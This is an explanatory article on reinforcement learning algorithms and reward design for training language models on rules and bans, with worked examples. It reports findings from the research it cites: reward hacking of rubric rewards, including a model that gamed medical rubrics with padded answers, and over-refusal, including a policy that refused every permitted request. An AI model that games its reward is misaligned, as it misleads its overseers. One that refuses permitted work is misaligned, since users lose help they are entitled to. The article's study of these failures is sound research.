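# Choosing a reinforcement learning algorithm to train language models on rules and prohibited behaviours

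## Reinforcement learning on language models: the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model trained on human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as a method for goals that are hard to specify. Following a written rule, such as one against giving medical advice, is often such a goal.

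Several algorithms can turn scores into changes to a model. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) all build on one equation, the policy gradient. According to Lambert, policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate whether an answer was better than average and how they limit each change to the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers.

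### Content, style and prohibited behaviour

A content rule determines what information an answer may contain. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model trained on 23 rules, one of which barred financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. A style rule determines how the model says something. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wanted refusals to contain a short apology and no judgement of the user. A prohibited behaviour is something the model must never do, whatever the request. Sparrow's rules, for example, barred threats and pretending to be human.

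A developer writing content rules must decide both which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to them. Mu and colleagues put the first decision in a content policy and the second in a behaviour policy, which assigns each category of request a type of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more tailored. For example, if a user asks for methods of self-harm, the model acknowledges the user's distress but withholds the methods. The model should comply with the remaining requests, including some that merely sound dangerous.

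A ban on medical advice mixes these kinds of rule. The developer states it as a prohibition, but applying it means judging content, by separating a dose for a particular user from general facts about a drug. The difference matters for training because every refusal has a tone, so the algorithm can learn about a style rule from any refusal, but it can learn what a ban excludes only from answers that break the ban.

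### Text generation as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

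The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the language model itself, treated as a rule for choosing the next token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) frames text generation as a standard reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, starting with the prompt alone. The action is the next token. Taking an action only appends that token to the text, so the environment is far more predictable than a robot's or a game's. The episode ends when the model emits a special end token. The model receives its reward at that point, and every earlier step has a reward of zero.

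Because one number rates the whole answer, many implementations treat the answer as a single action. Lambert notes that they also skip discounting, the usual practice of valuing early rewards above late ones. Conversations can be treated the same way. In Sparrow's training, each episode was a single statement, with the preceding dialogue as its prompt.

Suppose a user writes that they weigh 60 kilograms and asks how much ibuprofen to take for a bad back. The rule forbids medical advice but allows general information about drugs. The policy samples eight answers. Seven follow the rule, either by declining or by explaining what ibuprofen is for and sending the user to a pharmacist. The eighth breaks it by naming a dose. A checker gives each of the seven a rule reward of 1 and the eighth a rule reward of 0. The rule reward is the part of the reward that measures whether an answer followed the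 written rules. Developers usually combine it with a score for general quality from a reward model, a trained model that predicts how a human or an AI judge would rate the answer.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, that is the reward R of every possible answer, weighted by the answer's probability:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), summed over all answers y

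Nobody can list all possible answers, so the developer needs a way to improve J from a few samples. Lambert gives a three-step derivation. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest.

1. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters, only its probability does, so ∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x).
2. By the chain rule, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π · ∇ log π.
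3. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), which is an average over answers that the policy itself produces.

The result is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E stands for the average over sampled answers. The algorithm samples some answers and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so raising it means raising that of each token. The algorithm doesn't need to differentiate the reward, so a yes or no from a rule checker is enough. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced updates of this form under the name REINFORCE and proved that, on average, they point in a direction that increases the expected reward.

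For the eight answers about ibuprofen, plain REINFORCE computes

(1/8) · [ 1 · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + 1 · ∇ log π(y₇ | x) + 0 · ∇ log π(y₈ | x) ]

The update pushes up all seven compliant answers with equal weight, whether they refuse flatly or helpfully refer the user to a pharmacist. Every token in those answers gets the same weight, including tokens that have nothing to do with the rule. The answer that named a dose has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the update. Williams links this special case, with rewards of 0 and 1 and nothing subtracted from them, to an older scheme called "reward-inaction", in which only success changes the system. An appendix to the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) shows that, for language models, the update has the same direction as fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

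The violation still becomes less likely, because probabilities sum to one. In a toy example, the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of following the rule, and currently complies with probability 7/8. Each compliant answer pushes the log-odds up by 1 − 7/8 = 1/8, and the average over the eight samples is 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.109. With a step size of 1, the violation rate falls from 12.5% to about 11.4%. Oddly, eight compliant answers would have raised the log-odds by more, 0.125, and eight violations would not have changed them at all.

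This training is called online, or on-policy, because it averages over the policy's own samples. The answers must come from the current policy, so the developer generates new ones as the model changes. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Han and Hu point out that large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

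### Baseline, advantage and critic

Plain REINFORCE gives noisy updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes this to the raw reward, which can fluctuate widely from sample to sample and makes the updates fluctuate too. Part of the problem is that rewards have no natural zero. Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, where A earns 11 and B earns 10. As before, one number, the log-odds of A, controls the policy. Sampling A pushes it up by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling B pushes it down by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The average update is 0.25 towards A, the better answer, but any single update is at least 20 times that size, and half the time it points towards B.

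The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, ideally the expected reward for that prompt. With a baseline of 10.5, answer A scores +0.5 and answer B scores −0.5. Sampling A raises the log-odds of A by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sampling B also raises them by 0.25, because lowering the probability of B raises that of A. The average update is the same as without the baseline, and the noise is gone because both samples give the same update.

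The average never moves, whatever the baseline b, and the proof is one line. The baseline's contribution to the gradient is

E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from an answer's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, a constant whose gradient is zero. The proof requires b to be independent of that answer, given the prompt. The baseline may therefore depend on the prompt and, as Han and Hu add, on the rewards of other answers sampled for the same prompt.

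How much noise a baseline removes depends on the case. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calls the expected reward the optimal baseline, which is exactly true only if the size of an answer's gradient is unrelated to its reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) starts from the exact optimum, which weights rewards by the size of their gradients, and simplifies it for text to an average reward weighted by answer length. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers, a compliant one with reward 1 that it gives nine times in ten and a violation with reward 0. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 makes the updates noisier, because their sizes are then 0.01 for the compliant answer and 0.81 for the violation, compared with 0.1 and 0 under plain REINFORCE. But a real language model has countless compliant answers, and plain REINFORCE adds noise by raising the probability of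 whichever ones it samples at the expense of the rest. A baseline near the expected reward removes most of this noise, which is absent from the two-answer example.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, which measures how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a baseline, training can therefore directly reduce the probability of an answer that breaks a rule, if it scores below the baseline.

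A developer can get the baseline from a critic, also called the value function, which is a second learned model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. The critic can make a prediction after every token, so it can also help assign credit to individual tokens within an answer. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.8 when the model has written "for your back, you could take" and 0.1 once the next token begins a number of milligrams. That token gets an advantage of −0.7, while harmless tokens earlier in the sentence get advantages near zero. These advantages are only as accurate as the critic's predictions, and training a critic takes memory and computation. A2C and PPO use a critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. RLOO works in a similar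 way.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

A policy that chases reward without restraint tends to go wrong. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, list the familiar failures: answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, degenerate text, and a collapse onto a few stock outputs. The usual protection is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, together with a charge for drifting away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

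KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], averaged over answers y from the policy π

Here π₀ is the reference model. To estimate the divergence, the developer samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under both models, and takes the difference. It grows when the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The full objective is then to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

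The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller β leaves the policy freer to change in ways that increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution in theory, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give in their tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With a rule reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(1/β). If the reference model breaks a rule in 12.5% of answers, the best policy breaks it in 5% at β = 1, in 1.9% at β = 0.5 and in about six per million at β = 0.1. As long as β is above zero, the best policy still sometimes breaks the rule.

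Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that recent recipes for models that use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. One reason is that a reward from an automatic check, such as a program's tests, is harder to exploit than one from a reward model. This reason is weaker for a rule that an AI judge has to interpret. Another is that online training seems to favour solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty.

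### Why a ban is an awkward target

A policy that refuses every request never breaks a prohibition. Glaese and colleagues note that an agent that always responds "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. More generally, Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is 0 or 1, every policy that always passes the check earns the same maximum reward, including one that repeats a single acceptable answer. Plain REINFORCE therefore does not favour a varied, useful policy over one that always refuses, if both always pass.

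A KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring policies close to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the reference model with its violations removed and the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. On the ibuprofen question, that policy would keep the reference model's ratio of pharmacist referrals to refusals. But this is the optimum over all conceivable policies, and a real network can only approximate it. Dymetman argues that, in that case, lowering β drives training towards a small number of safe outputs. Developers therefore also reward helpfulness and include prompts that the model should answer, because the ban alone does not penalise over-refusal, which is the refusal of requests that the rules allow.

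A ban is even harder to train when violations are rare. The ibuprofen example, with one violation in eight answers, assumes a high rate. If the rate is one in a thousand, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a violation, and in the rest the rule reward is the same for every answer. Zhao and colleagues observe that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the policy samples it. Otherwise the probability falls indirectly, because other answers become more likely or because the model generalises from similar ones. As the policy improves, it samples fewer violations and gets fewer direct corrections. Yet a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand violations in a billion conversations. DeepMind faced this problem before it began training Sparrow. The starting model produced harmful language only infrequently or when users provoked it, so the researchers wrote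 their rules first and then asked people to try to make the model break them.

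## How a rule becomes a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm receives only a number for each answer, not the rule behind it. The developer needs a judge to decide whether the answer followed each rule, and a formula to combine the verdicts into that number. Developers have used human raters, language models and ordinary programs as judges, and have added, averaged and multiplied their verdicts. A mistake in the judge or the formula affects the trained model whichever algorithm the developer chooses.

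### A classifier trained on human judgements

DeepMind trained a rule classifier on conversations in which raters tried to make Sparrow break one of its 23 rules. Each rater then marked on a five-point scale whether the model had broken the rule. Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 of these dialogues, each rated on one or more rules. They reduced the scale to "break" or "follow" and discarded the "unsure" ratings.

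The classifier is a language model, fine-tuned from the 70-billion-parameter model on which Sparrow was built. Its prompt contains the dialogue, then a yes/no question about whether Sparrow followed one rule, with the text of that rule included. Training raises the probability of the answer that the human rater gave. After training, the probability of "yes" is the score for that rule, so 23 questions produce 23 scores between 0 and 1. Because the dialogue comes before the rule in the prompt, the system can process the dialogue once and reuse that computation for every rule.

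Asking about specific rules worked better than asking about harm in general. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same small set of dialogues and tested how well each detected whether a dialogue broke any rule. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation as worse than a random compliant dialogue, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier that was given the rules scored 0.85, and the general safety classifier scored 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. Human raters also agreed more often about specific rules than about a general ban on harmful statements.

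The reward for an answer combines the rule scores with a preference score, which predicts how much human raters would like the answer:

R = P̃ + (1/23) · (r̃₁ + r̃₂ + … + r̃₂₃) − β · T − γ · F

Here P is the preference score and r₁ to r₂₃ are the rule scores. T is the number of tokens in the answer, and β is a small per-token penalty that encourages shorter answers. F is 1 if the answer is badly formatted and 0 otherwise, and γ is large. The tilde stands for whitening, which means subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, so a whitened score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Without whitening, the preference score, which has no fixed range, could outweigh the rule scores, which only range from 0 to 1.

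The classifier depends on its labels, and some rules had far fewer than others. DeepMind gathered 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, 1,168 for the rule against medical advice and only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression, partly to spare raters from distressing material. Raters also disagreed about subtle rules, such as the rule against microaggressions. A developer can add a rule by inserting its text into the prompt, but needs new human ratings to check whether the classifier applies it correctly.

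The preference score can also favour answers that another term of the reward penalises for breaking a rule. Many of the people who chose between answers had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly picked answers that broke a rule.

### AI preferences guided by a constitution

Researchers at Anthropic replaced the human judgements of harm with a language model's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts from 16 written principles, which the researchers chose informally for the experiment. A model generates two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harmful content. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model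 assigns to A and B, rescaled to sum to one, become the label for that pair.

Bai and colleagues used these labels to train a preference model before reinforcement learning. The training data combined 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model's score is the reward, so the principles have no direct role once reinforcement learning begins, and a low score doesn't show which principle an answer violated.

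Using probabilities as labels gave much better results than recording only the winner. This may be because a label of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. In the standard preference model, an answer that scores d higher than another wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a label of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by clamping every such label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap implied by any one comparison to about 0.4.

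With too much training, some policies still became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The trained models were almost never evasive, an improvement on Anthropic's earlier models.

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the definition of harm to the feedback model. A company that wants one kind of request refused briefly and another answered in full needs more detailed instructions. Mu and colleagues also argue that detail can be lost when a developer distils instructions into a reward model by training it on comparisons, whether people or an AI made them.

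### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had met this problem with human data. They gave experienced annotators detailed guidelines, asked them to rate four answers per prompt from 1 to 7, and trained a reward model on the ratings. The first policy trained against it refused every permitted request in the evaluation set and got a perfect score for safety. This happened because only a third of the examples for permitted requests included a refusal with a bad rating, so across the data refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The researchers added bad refusals from a list of about 50 to the data and trained again.

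Their alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, skips the distillation and breaks the policy into propositions, which are yes/no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it judges the user or that it provides some of what the user requested. A grader, a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, reads the conversation and the answer and outputs "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is a feature, written φ. Other features combine several propositions into classes, such as an ideal refusal or an answer with disallowed content. The reward used 20 features for requests that call for a hard refusal, 23 for those that call for a soft refusal and 18 for permitted requests.

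The total reward is linear in these features:

R_total = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_help comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights w determine how much each feature counts. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, they might generate one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. They then minimised a hinge loss over every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b:

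loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point more than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.5 to an answer that names a dose of ibuprofen and 1.0 to one that refers the user to a pharmacist. The grader assigns "gives a personal dose" a probability of 0.9 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second. If this proposition has weight w, the loss is max(0, 2.5 + 0.8w), which reaches zero at w = −3.125. The referral then scores about 0.69 and the answer with the dose about −0.31.

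A less accurate grader might give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weight would then have to be −12.5, and the harmless referral would lose five points even though it did not violate the rule. This is one way a bad grader can lead to over-refusal.

Larger graders were much more accurate. On 518 answers that Mu and colleagues had labelled by hand, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly on average. Graders built with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its computing power scored 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, the last of which is worse than chance. When the researchers trained policies with graders of different sizes, the policies were about equally safe, but those trained with larger graders made fewer needless refusals.

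The 518 answers were also the only human labels the method needed, and they served to refine the grader's prompts. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content. The resulting policies generally refused more permitted requests than those trained with fitted weights, although some were safer.

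The main comparison was between three policies, all trained with PPO. Members of the research team judged the policies' answers without knowing which policy had produced each one. The last column gives the results of a separate, automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Source of the reward | Answers without unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 | WildChat answers without unsafe content |
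|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives unsafe answers and needless refusals equal weight. Rule-Based Rewards had the highest F1 score, but their lead over the helpfulness-only policy is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The difference between those two is much clearer on WildChat. A developer who considers an unsafe answer far worse than a needless refusal might still choose the policy trained on human safety data, which gave fewer unsafe answers in both tests.

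The method suits rules that can be split into statements a grader can easily check. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is, and suggest leaving those to the ordinary reward model.

### Programmatic checks

If a rule concerns what a model does with its tools, a program can often check compliance from a log, without a language model as judge. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for models that use tools, includes a baseline of this type. Its reward multiplies a score for completing the response by yes/no indicators. If the request is harmful, the reward is zero unless the model refuses and calls no tool. If the request is benign, the reward is zero unless the model calls a tool, which penalises over-refusal. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training models, many safety criteria concern whether the model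 placed a particular medical order, which can be checked by querying the audit log.

A program gives the same result for the same answer every time, regardless of how persuasive the answer is. But it can check only what someone has expressed in code. For the ban on medical advice, a program could search for a number followed by "mg". It would flag a general statement about the strengths of tablets sold in pharmacies and miss the advice to "take two of those".

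### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric replaces the program with a list of criteria in plain language, often written for one particular prompt, and a language model judges each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a programmatic check as a rubric with a single criterion. In general, their reward is a weighted average:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

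Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. For each prompt, a language model generated 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labelled their importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, such as avoiding misinformation, had a weight of 0.9. An answer that fails one pitfall criterion can therefore make up the loss exactly by meeting three optional ones.

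Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, this method improved results by up to 31% over a judge that scored answers without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt, so developers whose rules are the same in every conversation may get better results by adapting them to the prompt. For the ibuprofen question, a judge may do better with "does not tell the user how much ibuprofen to take" than with "does not give medical advice".

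Judging each criterion separately adds computation and introduces distortions. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of requests to the judge grows with the number of criteria. They select the criteria worth checking with a model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of a single underlying quality. With GRPO, the resulting reward beat the usual sum over criteria by 1.7 points on average across four test sets. The method assumes that all the criteria indicate the same quality. This is doubtful for a prohibition, because an answer that breaks it by naming a dose may be excellent in every other respect.

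Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the reward. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a judge may separate success from failure more sharply on some criteria than on others. If complying with one rule raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and complying with another raises it only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first rule counts four times as much. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the imbalance but produces many ties, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one tied answer to another.

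Content is also harder to improve than style. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts that averaged 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed to meet some criteria for content and factual accuracy.

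A more serious problem is that high scores on some criteria can make up for failures on others. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as the general form of a rubric reward and describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the sum itself. Its researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with GRPO. The model's score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which checked whether the answer made the right decision for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

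The researchers had found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of rewording an answer. When the reward is a sum, advice to drink plenty of water can add as much to it as the decision to call an ambulance, and is much easier to produce.

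They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the verdicts were combined. When related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. When the judge gave one score for the whole list, it recovered to 36.7. Changing the weights left it at 25.3, and shorter answers left it at 27.1. A full redesign, which rewrote the groups of criteria and cancelled a group's credit for a serious failure, reached 36.8. None of these came close to the untrained model's 54.1, so the method of combination explains only part of the loss. Partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

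### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a product instead of a sum when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for an answer as

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1 and both scored by reward models. A fully compliant answer has s = 1 and a severe or definite violation has s = 0, with borderline cases in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't assist or a safe alternative to what the user wanted.

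Suppose a flat refusal to the ibuprofen question has s = 1 and h = 0.1, a referral to a pharmacist has s = 1 and h = 0.6, and an answer that names a dose has s = 0 and h = 1. Multiplying s and h gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0. Adding them would give 1.1, 1.6 and 1.0, so the violation would score only slightly below the refusal, and would score above it if the developer weighted helpfulness 20% more heavily. With multiplication, that change would scale every reward by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Multiplication also gives a flat refusal almost no reward.

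Helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation. An answer that hints at a dose, with s = 0.7 and h = 1, would receive a reward of 0.7, which is higher than the referral's. This is reasonable if harm comes in degrees, but a developer who wants an absolute ban has to give every violation a safety score of zero. The scores must also never be negative. Whitened scores of −1 and −2 have a product of +2, so an answer worse than average on both counts would receive a high reward.

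Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training on refusals, using two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. When they compared pairs of answers, they found the new model's more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%. Automated grading showed the clearest safety gains on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, and a small decline on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplication, because the new model was also trained on different example answers.

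### One violation among 23 rules

The choice of formula matters more as the list of rules grows. Suppose a classifier like Sparrow's scores each answer on 23 rules, where each score is the probability that the answer followed that rule. An answer that follows every rule scores 0.98 on each. A second answer is identical except that it names a dose, so it scores 0.02 on the ban on medical advice. A third breaks no rule, but because its wording is unusual, it scores only 0.93 on each.

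| How the scores are combined | Clean answer | One clear violation | Clean answer, less certain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22.54 | 21.58 | 21.39 |
| Average | 0.980 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Geometric mean | 0.980 | 0.827 | 0.930 |
| Product | 0.628 | 0.013 | 0.188 |
| Minimum | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.930 |

Averaging the scores reduces the violation to a loss of about 0.04 and ranks the answer that names a dose above the harmless but unusual one. Adding them gives the same order, because the sum is 23 times the average. The choice matters once the developer adds other terms, such as a preference score, because each new rule reduces the weight of the others under an average but not under a sum.

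Glaese and colleagues used several of these formulas for different purposes. They averaged the rule scores in Sparrow's training reward. To pick the best of several candidate answers from Sparrow, they used the geometric mean multiplied by a preference factor. To predict whether a dialogue broke any rule, they took the highest violation probability, which is equivalent to the minimum in the table.

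Whitening partly protects Sparrow's training reward from dilution. If answers break a rule at a rate of p, and the classifier correctly scores every answer as 0 or 1, the whitened scores of a compliant answer and a violation differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a rule broken in 12.5% of answers, that is about 3.0, and averaging over 23 rules reduces it to 0.13. The answer that names a dose would then earn a higher total reward than the referral if human raters preferred it by just over 0.13 standard deviations. The penalty rises to 0.44 at a violation rate of 1% and to 1.38 at 0.1%, so it is weakest for the rules that the policy breaks most often. Whitening the average instead of each rule's score would cancel the division by 23.

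A developer could give serious rules a larger weight, either fixed in advance or adjusted during training as in constrained methods. Multiplying the scores or taking the minimum avoids choosing a weight, but makes the reward much more sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of 23 rules, and the errors are independent, 37% of clean answers will trigger at least one false alarm. A product or minimum would remove most of the reward for all of those answers. With an average, a false alarm would barely lower the reward, but neither would a real violation, for the same reason.

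*HealthCraft* limits this risk by treating only some criteria as absolute. If the model fails any criterion marked as safety-critical, the reward is zero, however well it does on the rest. For a list like Sparrow's, a developer might treat threats and medical advice this way and average the rules about repetition and staying on topic. However, an answer with one serious violation then gets the same reward as an answer with five, so the algorithm cannot learn that the first is closer to acceptable. Something similar happened in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* when the researchers merged all the criteria for a prompt into a single group. The policy generated answers in sets of eight, and in about two thirds of those sets, all eight answers then received the same reward.

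## Advantage actor-critic, as used to train Sparrow

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a policy gradient method that uses a critic's prediction as the baseline. The actor is the policy, which writes the answers, and the critic predicts their rewards. A2C descends from a method that Mnih, Badia and colleagues tested on video games and simulated motor control in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In that method, many copies of the agent ran in parallel, and each updated a shared network without waiting for the others. DeepMind trained Sparrow with a synchronous version, which makes a single update after the whole batch of answers is finished.

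### The algorithm step by step

1. Draw a batch of prompts, and have the current policy write an answer y to each prompt x.
2. Score each finished answer to get its reward R.
3. Before each token, have the critic predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Call this prediction Vₜ.
4. Subtract it from the reward to get the token's advantage, Aₜ = R − Vₜ.
5. Take one gradient step on the policy, in the direction of Σ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of each answer and averaged over the batch.
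6. Take one gradient step on the critic, to reduce its squared error (R − Vₜ)².
7. Discard the batch and start again with the updated policy.

The critic's prediction for a token depends only on what comes before that token, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged applies to each token. A badly wrong critic therefore makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction.

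Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 throughout the eight answers about ibuprofen. Each of the seven compliant answers gets an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and the answer that names a dose gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The update is

(1/8) · [ 0.1 · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + 0.1 · ∇ log π(y₇ | x) − 0.9 · ∇ log π(y₈ | x) ]

In the toy policy with one adjustable number, the log-odds of following the rule, this raises the log-odds by 0.109. Plain REINFORCE gave the same figure for this batch, but 90% of the change now comes from the violation. The two methods differ more clearly on other batches:

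| Batch of eight answers | Change in log-odds, plain REINFORCE | Change in log-odds, A2C with a critic at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 compliant | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| 7 compliant, 1 violation | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 6 compliant, 2 violations | 0.094 | 0.206 |
| 8 violations | 0 | 0.788 |

With the critic, the correction grows with the number of violations in a batch and is small when there are none. The average reward in the original batch was 0.875, so the critic's update lowers its prediction slightly from 0.9. If the policy then breaks the rule less often, the prediction rises towards 1. Compliant answers then have almost no effect, while a rare violation gets an advantage close to −1.

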